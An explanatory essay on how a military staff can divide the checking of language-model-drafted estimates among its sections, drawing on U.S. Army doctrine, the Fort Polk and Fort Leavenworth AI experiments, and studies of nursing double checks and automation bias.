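# Dividing the checking of AI-drafted military estimates among staff sections, red teams and wargames

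## How a staff makes estimates and what a machine draft changes

An estimate is a staff's written assessment of a situation and of what that situation allows, which a commander uses when making a decision. *淺談美國陸軍「作戰進程」之持續判斷作為*, by two Taiwanese officers, 陳 and 唐 (2021), traces the form to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, which wanted a systematic procedure for solving military problems. The U.S. Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, developed the procedure further, and in 1910 the army wrote the "estimate of the situation" into its Field Service Regulations. For most of the time since then, officers wrote their estimates themselves. Some American staffs now have a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, write the first draft. It produces pages of fluent text in minutes, but someone still has to check whether they are right.

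### The staff and its fields

A staff is the group of officers who gather information, work out plans and write orders on a commander's behalf. Each of its sections is responsible for one field. In a division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more, G-1 handles personnel, G-2 intelligence, G-3 operations and G-4 logistics. Brigades and battalions use the letter S instead of G for the same jobs. A chief of staff (in a brigade, the executive officer) keeps the sections on one timetable.

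The U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2019), its main manual on planning and running operations, divides planning between the commander and the staff. The commander personally leads the conceptual work of understanding the problem, setting the end state and choosing a broad approach. The staff handles most of the detail, and the manual's examples are movement tables, fuel consumption, target lists, weapon effects and time-distance factors. Nearly all of this detail can be checked in principle. For example, a logistics officer with the unit reports and a calculator can find out whether a fuel figure is right.

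The army also sorts its work by purpose. The U.S. Army's *Operations* (2019) has six warfighting functions, each of them a group of tasks together with the people, organizations and systems that perform them:

- command and control: the commander's decisions, and the posts and networks that carry them
- movement and maneuver: getting forces into a position of advantage over the enemy
- intelligence: the enemy, the terrain, the weather and the civilian population
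- fires: artillery, rockets and air strikes
- sustainment: supply, transport, maintenance, medical care and personnel
- protection: keeping the force alive, from air defense to decontamination

A staff may organize its estimates by function or by section, according to The Company Leader's guide for officers, *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022). The two overlap but don't correspond one to one. Sustainment, for example, includes the G-4, the G-1 and the surgeon. The choice therefore determines who is responsible for a given sentence in the draft.

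### Seven steps from mission to order

The U.S. Army plans larger operations using the military decision-making process, which ADP 5-0 describes as an iterative method for understanding a mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. A course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission. A staff normally takes the seven steps of the process in order, going back when it learns something that changes an earlier conclusion. 陳 and 唐 follow the estimates through all seven steps, and the right-hand column below draws on their account and adds the red team.

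| Step | What happens | Where estimates and checks enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | The staff reads the higher headquarters' order and warns subordinate units | Each section brings its estimate up to date |
| 2. Mission analysis | The staff works out tasks, constraints, facts, assumptions and risks | Estimates supply the facts and assumptions; a red team can attack the assumptions |
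| 3. Course of action development | Planners design one or more ways to do the job | Estimates show the strengths and weaknesses of each; a red team can question the reasoning |
| 4. Course of action analysis | The staff wargames each option | Estimates supply the figures that the players use |
| 5. Course of action comparison | The staff weighs the options against common criteria | Each section recommends the option that its field can best support |
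| 6. Course of action approval | The commander chooses | Sections keep their estimates current for what follows |
| 7. Orders production | The staff writes and issues the order | Sections correct the text where the facts have moved |

Wargaming, in which the staff plays an option turn by turn against the enemy's likely responses, is a separate step in the process. Some headquarters also have a red team, a group outside the planning team that challenges the planners' assumptions and reasoning. They can bring it in at several points rather than at one set step. (Soldiers often also use "red" for the officers who play the enemy in the wargame, but those officers do a different job.) The staff uses the estimates throughout the process, so a wrong figure that enters at step 2 can pass through the wargame, the comparison and the commander's choice, and reach the order looking better supported than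 it did at the start.

### The running estimate

Each section maintains a running estimate throughout this process. ADP 5-0 defines it as "the continuous assessment of the current situation", used to determine whether the current operation "is proceeding according to the commander's intent" and whether "planned future operations are supportable". The second use matters more for planning. When the G-4 calls an attack supportable, it is asserting that the fuel, ammunition and trucks exist, are where the plan needs them, and will still be there on the day of the attack.

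Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper from the army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, give the contents that the planning manual FM 5-0 prescribes:

- facts
- assumptions
- the status of friendly forces, including the location, activity and combat power of units two echelons down
- enemy activities and capabilities
- civil considerations
- conclusions and recommendations, with the associated risk

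They rank the last item, recommendations, highest because it drives the commander's decision, and they complain that many staffs bury it under raw data. They compare a good estimate to a sum. If the facts are two, four and three, the commander needs to hear the conclusion, "nine", but the staff must be able to show its work on request so that others can check it. They also cite a warning in the army's staff manual, FM 6-0, that when a staff lets its running estimates lapse, mistakes and gaps can get into the plan and mislead the commander.

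The list mixes different kinds of claims. A checker can compare a fact with a record, but an assumption has no record yet, so the checker can only ask whether it is reasonable and whether the plan needs it. A recommendation can be wrong even when all the facts beneath it are right. An officer who has confirmed every number in a draft has therefore not yet checked the part that Villanueva and colleagues care about most.

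### What checking costs, and who used to pay

Checking whether the claims in a draft are right takes both officer-hours and elapsed time. Six officers working side by side for an hour use six officer-hours but only one hour of elapsed time, and headquarters are usually shorter of elapsed time. American staffs try to follow a rule of leaving two-thirds of the available planning time to subordinate units, so each hour a division spends checking comes out of its own third or its brigades' time.

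When a person writes an estimate, they do much of the checking while drafting it. To write "The lead brigade has enough fuel to reach the river without a halt," a logistics officer has to collect the fuel reports, count the vehicles, look up their consumption, measure the route and multiply. In doing so, the officer tests most of what the sentence asserts, but the staff records those hours as drafting in its timetable. A reviewer can then get by with skimming the estimate and asking a few pointed questions, because the author can answer them.

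A language model can produce the same sentence without anyone having worked through the facts, and the wording doesn't show the difference. Suppose a section used to spend four hours on its estimate, three working through the facts and one writing. A machine draft saves the hour of writing, but it saves the other three only if nobody does that work, which removes a check. The actual saving is probably between one and four hours. A draft helps the checker see which facts to look up, but the checker has no memory of where its numbers came from. Human drafters can skip the work too, as when a tired captain pastes last week's fuel figure into this week's slide. Review that added an hour to most of a day's drafting becomes most of the job when drafting takes minutes.

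A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division encountered this during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on its staff, described the experience for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. The lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at the map for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail and a tool transcribed them. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first-draft brigade order in the correct format. The brigade produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in roughly twenty-three hours, which the captains call well ahead of what most brigade staffs manage.

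They also list what the tools got wrong over the planning cycle: incorrect unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map by which a headquarters coordinates movement), control measures with plausible names that were not in the original order, and time-distance calculations off by thirty to sixty minutes. Some of these errors take much more work to find than others. An officer can check a unit designation against the list of units in seconds, but has to search the whole order to confirm that a control measure is not in it. A march time that is forty minutes out can look plausible, so somebody has to redo the calculation to find the error.

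The captains write that the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the machine's output as validated. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a list of caught errors omits any that the chiefs missed. The article gives neither a count of errors nor the hours the chiefs spent. The brigade had also kept the favorable arrangement for the draft order, with officers thinking the operation through and describing it aloud before the machine wrote anything.

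### The Leavenworth experiment

An experiment at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, the Fort Leavenworth school for mid-career officers, went further and had the machine write the estimates themselves. Thad Weist, an instructor there, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student, describe it in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, April 2026). Fourteen students carried out step 2, mission analysis, in the usual way, with minimal help from AI. Two others did the same step with AI agents they built on Vantage, Palantir's software platform. Each agent was a language model with standing instructions and a set of documents to work from.

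The two students first considered one agent for each warfighting function, which would have copied the staff's own division of labor. They dropped that in favor of three core agents and later added a fourth:

- The Overall agent took in all the scenario documents, the doctrine and the commander's guidance. It wrote the running estimates for every function, along with the facts, assumptions, tasks, constraints, shortfalls and risks.
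- The intelligence agent worked only from the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine. It described the terrain and the enemy and listed what the staff did not yet know.
- The Combined agent played the executive officer or operations officer. It merged the output of the other two into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for judging courses of action.
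- The briefing agent turned all of this into slides. It had no access to the original scenario documents.

All four ran on what the article calls "GPT-4.1 equivalents". To avoid bias, the students used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to generate the agents' instructions. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so it was already a year old when the results appeared, and newer models may well do better.

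The article says the human staff took about five hours, but the parts it lists add up to five and a half: four and a half hours of analysis, half an hour on slides and half an hour of rehearsal. The AI team took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. The article rates the AI products by their "equivalence" to the human ones, where 100% means an exact match. The whole AI briefing scored 60%, or 90% without the slides that depended heavily on graphics. The intelligence portion scored 30% with graphics counted, because the agent could describe an obstacle map in words but could not draw one. Weist and Kepley judged the AI's problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students', and its running estimates "similarly robust".

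The gap in labor is much wider than the gap in time. If everyone worked throughout, fourteen people would use 70 officer-hours in five hours, compared with four for the pair. The machine draft therefore saves roughly 66 officer-hours and three hours on the clock, and a staff that spends more than that making the draft safe to use gains nothing from it. The actual saving is smaller because someone still has to draw the maps.

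The experiment does not show whether the checking would fit inside that time, because it measured neither error rates nor checking time. Equivalence measures only how alike the two products are, so a machine product would score higher by repeating the students' mistakes than by correcting them. The article does not identify the raters or describe the scoring method, and it reports no count of false claims for either team, so the 90% does not mean that nine statements in ten were true. To measure accuracy and checking time, someone would have had to check both sets of estimates against the scenario documents, claim by claim, and time the work.

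The machine's products lacked elements such as risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attributed to gaps in the instructions. Yet they had included risks among the outputs assigned to the Overall agent, and FM 5-0 calls for risk to be attached to every recommendation. Such an omission is hard to catch when reading line by line, because every line on the page may be correct. In this case a complete human product was available for comparison, but a staff that uses the machine to save time will not have one.

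Weist and Kepley themselves warn that officers may accept polished text too readily, that juniors may lose the skill of writing estimates, and that a coherent draft may hide trade-offs a human staff would have argued over. They propose rigorous human validation and training in how to instruct the tools. That may be the right answer, but it relies on validation, and the experiment did not measure how much effort that takes or how often it succeeds.

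The design of the agents can also make errors harder to notice. When fourteen students write the estimates, one who misreads the order puts an error into one estimate, and another who has read the same paragraph correctly may notice that the two don't fit. The Overall agent wrote every function's estimate, so a single misreading could enter all of them and leave them consistent with one another. The briefing agent worked only from those estimates and had nothing to compare them with. A staff already has other ways to catch errors: the sections that keep the running estimates, the red team if it has one, and the wargame. Can these do the checking that used to happen during the writing, and do they still work if every section uses the same model?

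## Checking each part of the draft in the section that owns it

The most obvious way to divide the checking is to send each statement in a machine draft to the staff section that already follows its subject. This requires no new people, since every section keeps a running estimate. But those estimates must be good, and every important statement must have an owner.

### From draft to claims

Suppose a model has drafted this estimate for a division that must cross a river: "The lead brigade leaves at 0400 and reaches the river at 0900. It has enough fuel to get there without a halt. One enemy battalion holds the far bank. The bridge company also arrives at 0900. The attack is supportable."

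A plans officer first breaks the passage into claims, each small enough to be right or wrong on its own. Each claim then goes to the section that holds the relevant facts.

| Claim | Owner | What the owner compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| The brigade's march takes five hours | G-3 | Route, length of the column, planned speed |
| The fuel lasts to the river | G-4 | Fuel reports, vehicle counts, consumption rates |
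| One enemy battalion holds the far bank | G-2 | Latest reports of enemy positions and losses |
| The bridge company arrives at 0900 | Staff engineer | The company's location, equipment and march time |
| The attack is supportable | Every section, for its own field | The conclusions in its running estimate |

If a claim agrees with the running estimate, the section passes it. If it doesn't, the draft is usually wrong and the section corrects it. Sometimes the draft is right because the model worked from a newer order than the section did, and the section corrects its running estimate instead. If two sections hold different figures for the same thing, or a correction is large enough to change the plan, the matter goes to the chief of staff, who has the authority to settle it.

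A plans officer who pulls out only the sentences with numbers will miss the word "supportable" in the last row, and the commander acts on that word.

Correcting one part of the draft can also require changes in others. If the G-3 changes the march from five hours to six, the crossing time moves, and so does the artillery plan that depends on it. The three captains who described the Fort Polk exercise for the Modern War Institute write that every refinement to a plan changes timelines, tasks and matrices, and that their brigade used an AI tool to handle this work. The tool saves a lot of tedious work, but it also rewrites text that a section has already approved. The section therefore has to know which version it approved and check whatever has changed since.

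### Why the owner and not a generalist

If one capable officer checks the whole draft instead, verifying a claim about fuel means finding out who holds the fuel reports, asking for them, waiting, and making sense of the answer. The logistics section still has to spend time on the request. A logistics officer who already has the reports open can often settle the same claim in a minute or two.

The owning section should also check its part more accurately. Someone who works with the fuel figures every day knows that one battalion always reports late, or that some of the trucks on the list have no drivers. A generalist without that knowledge falls back on judging whether a sentence sounds reasonable, and language models are very good at writing sentences that do.

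Some indirect evidence for this comes from the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, which gave a small number of students a language model in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that students used it more when working outside their own specialty. An army artillery officer, for example, was much keener on it when the exercise made him a sustainment or information planner. Students working inside their specialty often found the output redundant. An expert who finds a draft redundant already has something to compare it with. The findings also imply that the officers most inclined to rely on the model were the least able to catch its mistakes. However, these students were using the tool rather than checking drafts, and the study relied on surveys and usage records and did not measure accuracy.

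The section responsible for part of a draft may lack the expertise to check it. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) collects what army trainers saw in four warfighter exercises, the ten-day simulated campaigns in which division and corps staffs practice. The trainers found that aviation and air defense posts on corps staffs were often empty or filled by people without enough experience or influence. One corps addressed this by naming a combat aviation brigade commander as its aviation coordinating officer, who advised the corps commander and took part in the main targeting and synchronization meetings. A junior section could consult such an officer about a recommendation, but the officer probably wouldn't have time to go through a draft line by line while also commanding a brigade.

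### What the Fort Polk rotation adds

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division relied on its sections in roughly this way at Fort Polk. Most of the errors its section chiefs caught, such as inverted phase lines and faulty march times, fall in the operations section's area. The captains mention no wrong fuel figures or enemy strengths. The tools may not have made such errors, other sections may have caught them without the captains recording it, or no one may have noticed them. The list may also reflect the fact that two of the three authors worked in planning and operations.

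This account comes from participants who want the army to adopt the tools. They do not describe any later search of the published orders for mistakes that got through, so the rotation provides no estimate of the miss rate, the probability that a checker passes a wrong claim.

The brigade commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters about what appears to be the same rotation, which took place in April. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), he says every staff section had its own bot, set up with joint, army and division doctrine. He says the brigade could send out a warning order, the early notice that lets subordinate units start preparing, in under half an hour, while the captains say within one hour. Either would be fast, but the difference suggests that both figures are recollections rather than measurements.

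Bell and the captains agree that the brigade did not use AI to develop courses of action. Bell says this was because language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. Since officers had worked out the plan, the sections mostly had to check whether the AI had written it down correctly. Bell also says that the battalions finished their defensive plans 72 hours early and used the time to refine and rehearse them. Rehearsal is another chance to catch errors, since a company ordered to withdraw toward the enemy will probably question the order. Neither Bell nor the captains say whether the battalions found any errors.

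For checking, the captains mainly recommend that a brigade have "named validators by product class", along with a single source of truth and a process for version control. A product class is a type of document, such as warning orders or synchronization matrices (tables that show every unit's tasks over time). They think a brigade without these arrangements is worse off for adopting AI.

Naming one person to validate each product helps because work assigned to everyone tends to go undone. But a synchronization matrix contains claims from all six warfighting functions, so its validator won't be a specialist in most of them. It would probably be better for the named validator to make sure that every claim is sent to the section responsible for it and comes back reviewed, while the sections judge whether the claims are right.

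### When the running estimate is the weak part

The method assumes that the running estimate is more reliable than the draft. In American staffs it often isn't, judging by what the army's own trainers have seen.

One problem is that the information staffs rely on can be out of date. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 1*, from May 2024, quotes an observation by the Mission Command Training Program, which runs the warfighter exercises. The program observed that many working groups met at times that left their results out of date, so the boards that used those results often had inaccurate information. Headquarters also tend to put most of their people on the day shift, although divisions do much of their fighting at night. Running estimates go out of date overnight, and staffs then spend several hours catching up.

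*Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2*, the companion paper by Villanueva and colleagues from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, describes running estimates that staffs update once or twice a day, in time for meetings. If two updates are evenly spaced, a figure is six hours old on average when someone consults it and can be nearly twelve. A model can draft an estimate from the latest order in half an hour.

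A stale estimate can mislead the checker in two ways. The May 2024 paper opens with an imagined division that has just lost half of its bridging equipment during a river crossing. Its next planning meeting is three hours away, and its next written order is fourteen hours away. If a draft still lists all the equipment, an engineer who checks it against the morning's estimate will pass it. If the model's input included the report of the loss and the draft gives the right number, the same engineer may change it back to the wrong one. The second mistake is worse in one respect, because the wrong figure now has a section's approval.

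Many running estimates also contain little analysis. The trainers' observations for fiscal 2024 describe running estimates that overwhelm people with data and complexity, which is similar to the complaint about raw data in the Center for Army Lessons Learned paper. A G-4 whose estimate is a table of fuel stocks can check a sentence about fuel stocks, but to check whether the attack is supportable, the G-4 would have to do the analysis that the estimate lacks. Under pressure, it is tempting to accept the machine's conclusion because the numbers beneath it are right.

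Villanueva and colleagues advise showing the workings only on request. This is sensible when an officer who has done the work is briefing a busy commander. It is riskier with a machine draft, because a conclusion may have no workings behind it and nobody finds out until somebody asks. A staff could keep the briefing short and still require the section to attach its own calculation to each machine-written conclusion beforehand.

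Even a fresh, well-argued estimate can be wrong. The fiscal 2024 observations from the Center for Army Lessons Learned describe corps and divisions that struggled to assess how much damage they had done to the enemy. They often relied on single images or video reports of destroyed equipment, and they either overestimated or underestimated the enemy's remaining strength. The working groups that should have reconciled the figures rarely met. When a G-2 section in that position confirms that one battalion holds the far bank, it confirms only that the draft matches what the section believes. This helps keep a plan consistent, but it doesn't establish how many enemy soldiers are there.

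The trainers report trends without saying how many staffs showed each fault, and their job is to look for faults, so an average headquarters may do better. AI may also help keep running estimates up to date. Bell's brigade used it to process more than 25,000 spot reports from drones and other sources in ten days, which is over a hundred an hour and probably more than an intelligence section could read with care. But comparing the draft with the running estimate is a weaker check if a model has shaped both.

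### Claims that fall between sections

In the river example, the G-3 confirms that the brigade can reach the river at 0900, and the staff engineer confirms the same for the bridge company. Each march time is correct for its own column, but both depend on the only paved road in the area, which can't carry both columns at once, so one will be late. If it is the bridge company, the brigade will wait on the bank within range of enemy artillery.

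The claim that both arrive at 0900 is a spanning claim, because its truth depends on facts held by two or more staff sections. If each section checks only its own half, each will confirm it in good faith, and the claim will still be false. The plans officer could send the claim to both sections together and ask them to compare their inputs (here, the roads and the start times) as well as their answers. Noticing that the claim spans sections is harder, because the draft never mentions a road. Six warfighting functions make fifteen possible pairs, and some claims involve three or more functions, so a staff can't have every section meet with every other about every claim.

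Staffs had this kind of trouble long before language models. The trainers found that planners often integrated sustainment and protection poorly. They focused on maneuver and fires and assumed that the sustainment and protection planners would fit their resources to the finished plan. In some headquarters, commanders also met in closed session, and the chief of staff or the G-3 then passed the new guidance only to the plans team. The rest of the staff kept working from the old guidance, and most of the resulting products were developed in isolation. The Center for Army Lessons Learned notes that such a staff also loses a critical check when nobody briefs the whole plan back to confirm that its parts fit together and still meet the commander's intent.

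Checking by section could reproduce all of these problems. A protection officer who never heard the new guidance will test a new draft against the old purpose and may find nothing wrong. The remedy in the May 2024 paper is an integrated running estimate, which shows how each warfighting function affects the others. The engineer's entry for the bridge company would list the road it needs and the hours it needs it, so the G-3 could see the conflict. Keeping the estimate current takes discipline from every section, and many staffs have struggled to do this even with separate estimates.

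The executive officer at Fort Polk used a method that took less work. He had an AI tool generate pointed questions that cut across the functions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main effort breaches thirty minutes early, and took them to the synchronization meeting. The officers there had to combine their facts to answer. This seems a good use of a model, because a poor question wastes a minute of discussion instead of putting an error in the order, as a poor answer can. The captains say that it made the work more rigorous, but they don't say which problems it uncovered.

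### What the draft leaves out

Breaking a draft into claims does not reveal what the draft omits. In the Fort Leavenworth experiment, the machine's products lacked risk assessments, so no section would have received a claim about risk to check.

To catch omissions, a section has to start from its running estimate rather than the draft, pick out the items that matter most for this operation and look for each of them in the draft. Much of that list can come from Villanueva and colleagues, who ask sections to track scarce equipment such as bridging, decontamination gear and the radars that locate enemy guns, as well as the time it takes to get help from outside the unit, coordination over the rules of engagement, and the latest reports from neighboring and higher headquarters. A general-purpose draft can easily skip these items because the division may have only a few of each, and they may appear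 in one line of an annex.

This reverse check takes extra time, and it works only where somebody knows the missing fact. If the air defense post is empty, nobody looks for a missing air defense paragraph. The fiscal 2024 observations also warn commands to prepare for major wars in which forward command posts have few or no military lawyers. A draft that omits a legal limit on striking a particular target would then pass every section, because the one officer likely to notice the omission is somewhere else. The chief of staff can at least write down which fields have no qualified owner that day, so that nobody mistakes a lack of objections for approval.

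### Choices that the draft doesn't make

A draft can also be accurate and complete without addressing the main decision. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, describes this from his work as a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan. The command deals with military readiness, the alliance with Japan, policy and diplomacy, often at once and under different authorities. Its planners worked largely on classified networks with the Maven Smart System, which gave them Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and also tried Ask Sage, a service that offers several companies' models.

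The planners asked the models to help define the command's roles, missions and functions. The models kept producing frameworks that read well and organized the tasks cleanly, but each failed in a different place, usually because it put one of the command's roles beneath another. Denzel concludes that they failed because the command's work does not fit under a single purpose, not because of the prompts or the data. The planners recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and functions. The drafts were useful here because they took little effort to produce, so the planners could generate several, see where each one failed and ask why.

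Denzel worries about staffs that stop at the first draft. A plan with evenly weighted objectives and balanced lines of effort looks finished even if nobody has decided which objective gives way when trucks run short. He says he has seen staffs treat a model's coherent recommendation as a substitute for a decision. He argues that "no refinement of governance, weighting schemes, or review cycles" can replace setting priorities, because the data can't determine which priority is right. A commander has to choose it and answer for the result.

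This is one planner's experience of campaign planning, and much of a brigade order covers questions that do have right answers. But the argument applies to any plan in which two goals compete for the same resources. Checking by section may make the problem worse. If staff from six functions check whether the draft treats their field properly, each is likely to ask for another task or slightly more emphasis. The reverse check for omissions adds to this pressure. The draft comes back longer and more balanced, with less indication of what matters most.

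Denzel's conclusion is slightly too strong if it means that review doesn't help with priorities. Reviewers can find where the commander needs to make a choice, even though they can't make it themselves. Suppose the draft has the division attack in the north and the south on the same morning, and the G-4 works out that the trucks can support either attack but not both. The G-4 could cut both fuel allocations until the totals fit, but that would leave both attacks weak. It would be better to leave the conflict in the draft and ask the commander which attack matters more.

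## What dividing the check saves and what it costs

Telling staff sections to share the checking of a draft could mean division or duplication. In division, each claim has one checker, and the sections check different parts of the draft at the same time. In duplication, several people check the same claim. Sending each claim to the section that owns it is division. The staff finishes sooner, but if the G-4 passes a wrong fuel figure, nobody else is due to look at it. Duplication gives someone else a chance to catch the error but takes up that person's time.

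If six section chiefs initial an order but each reads only the paragraphs in his or her own field, each claim has had one check, even though the order looks as though six people have checked all of it.

### The cost of checking 120 claims

Suppose a draft contains 120 claims. Six sections own 15 claims each, and the other 30 are spanning claims, which involve two sections each. Assume that an owner needs two minutes to check a claim and anyone else needs six, and that settling a spanning claim takes five minutes from each of two officers, one from each section involved.

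| Arrangement | Officer-minutes | Elapsed minutes | Checks per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist from one of the sections | 660 | 660 | 1 |
| Six sections, each checking its own field | 480 | 80 | 1 |
| Six sections, plus six outsiders who check everything again at the same time | 1,200 | 120 | 2 |

The generalist needs 30 minutes to check 15 claims as an owner and 630 minutes to check the other 105 as an outsider, a total of 660 minutes. The six sections together need 180 minutes for the claims they own and 300 minutes for the spanning claims, a total of 480. Dividing the work therefore cuts the elapsed time by almost 90% but the labor by only about a quarter.

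Most of the remaining labor goes to coordination, since the quarter of the claims that span two sections take 300 of the 480 minutes. The generalist spends only 180 minutes on the same 30 claims because one person doesn't have to explain anything to a colleague. If 60 of the 120 claims spanned two sections, the sections would need 720 officer-minutes and the generalist 680, although the sections would still finish in two hours. A staff that wants to save labor should therefore start with the spanning claims. If an integrated running estimate let two officers settle each one in three minutes instead of five, it would save 120 minutes. Halving the time owners spend on their own claims would save only 90.

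Eighty minutes is also a best case, possible only if every section has the same amount to check and both officers are free whenever a spanning claim has to be checked. A draft for an attack probably contains far more about operations than about anything else. If the G-3 owned 40 of the 90 single-section claims and had a part in 20 of the 30 spanning ones, the total labor would not change, but that section would need three hours and the staff would have to wait for it.

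It is hard to move work from a busy expert to someone with more time. Engineers at Meta review one another's code changes, and a tool suggests who should review each one. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) changed the tool to favor people who had spent less time reviewing that week, and tested it in a randomized trial with 28,000 code authors. Based on past data, this was expected to cut the top-ranked reviewer's workload by 73%. The actual cut was 18%, because code authors skipped suggested reviewers who didn't suit the job, and reviews finished no sooner. Similarly, a logistics officer with a free hour may not be the right person to check the G-3's backlog of march tables.

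The full second check adds 720 officer-minutes, more than the first check took, because the outsiders own none of the claims. But if owners and outsiders each miss one wrong claim in five, and don't tend to miss the same ones, only one wrong claim in 25 gets past both.

### Longer drafts

These sums are based on a draft of fixed length, but a language model can make a document much longer with almost no effort from the person who asks for it. Weist, the Fort Leavenworth instructor who ran the mission analysis experiment with Kepley, describes a case in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, June 2026). For two weeks, 61 students at the Command and General Staff College played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division. One medical service officer, with little experience in targeting or planning intelligence collection, played the corps that gives the division its orders. To fill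 the gap, the faculty used an AI tool to write daily updates on neighboring divisions, reports on the enemy and assessments of battle damage.

Intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages with the model, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. Weist presents the added depth as a gain, and some of it may have been, since the longer summaries covered matters such as civil unrest and the reallocation of close air support. He also warns that heavy reliance on such tools can lead to "voluminous but shallow products". Weist is only one instructor, and he gives no figures for how accurate the summaries were or how long the students took to read them.

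If the number of claims grew in proportion to the pages, the invented draft would go from 120 claims to 800. The six sections would need 53 officer-hours to check them, or almost nine hours of elapsed time. Under the two-thirds rule, a headquarters with 24 hours before an operation can use eight of them itself, so the check alone would take longer than the time it has. The number of claims probably doesn't grow quite that fast, because longer text often repeats itself, but a longer draft also has more places where two paragraphs can contradict each other.

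The faculty also fed the model's summaries back into it for reference. This helped the model project the enemy's movements five days ahead, but a false statement in Monday's summary can become a source for Wednesday's. A staff that puts off checking a long product may then have to check everything built on it.

A page limit would help and costs nothing to set, but it leaves the model to choose what to drop.

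### Two nurses for one dose

A second check is worth the labor only if the second person really checks. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a drug before one of them gives it to the patient. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of whether this prevents errors and rated only three as good. Two of the three compared error rates, and only one of those found significantly fewer errors with double checking.

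The largest trial in the review, by Kruse and colleagues (1992), covered 129,234 doses over 46 weeks in a geriatric unit in Australia. Wards switched between using one nurse and two. Recorded errors were 2.98 per thousand doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, so the second nurse prevented about one recorded error per 1,200 doses. Errors also fell in all the wards as the trial went on, perhaps because the nurses knew they were being studied. The trial relied on voluntary reports for some kinds of error, so it probably missed many.

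Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested double checking more directly, by planting a wrong dose and a wrong drug in the treatment of a simulated patient and watching 43 pairs of nurses. Where hospital policy called for a single check, 9% caught the wrong dose, compared with 33% where it called for a double check. For the wrong drug, the figures were 54% and 100%. These differences are large, but the sample was small and the two groups handled different drugs. The double-check group had insulin, which nurses may treat with more care whatever the policy.

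Koyama and colleagues distinguish independent checks, in which the second nurse works out the answer alone, from primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as "It's five milligrams, can you check?" In the simulation, independent checks caught both planted errors more often.

Westbrook and colleagues then measured how often nurses check independently on real wards. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. To find the errors, another reviewer, who didn't know how each dose had been checked, compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent check for 1%, or 36 doses.

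Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors for doses where the hospital required a double check. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data fit anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 of these doses had no double check or an incomplete one, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses. They double-checked about a quarter of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The two results overlap too much to show that voluntary checks work better than required ones. People may check more carefully when they have decided for themselves that a check is needed, but the nurses who chose to check may also have been more careful to begin with.

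Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. At the rate in the Australian trial, that comes to more than 120 hours for each recorded error prevented. This figure is very rough because it combines data from two hospitals decades apart and leaves out unrecorded errors.

A double check can also be less complete than it appears on paper. Koyama and colleagues cite a British children's hospital where nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation, which took the most thought, only 30% of the time. In a hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

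The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, objects to giving up independent double checks on such thin evidence. That seems reasonable, because the studies hardly test independent checks, though they give little support to routine double checks as nurses usually do them.

### Pairs watching one machine

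Checking a draft from a language model also resembles monitoring an automated system that is usually right. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) asked in *Automation bias and errors* whether two people do this better than one. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. They flew simulated flights with an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The other instruments were always right, and the students knew it.

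On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through, which may have distracted them, though staff officers usually have other work too.

The experiment also tested three remedies. Telling people that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand, and how to avoid them, reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it did not help them catch the unannounced events, which correspond to what a draft leaves out in staff work.

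Skitka and her colleagues didn't record how much each person checked, so they couldn't tell why the pairs did no better. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) did record this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Their 36 participants supervised an automated process in a simulated chemical plant and could open the raw data to verify each of its 144 decisions. Half of them believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same decisions. On average, this group fully checked 85 decisions, while those working alone fully checked 112. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when sharing responsibility for a task.

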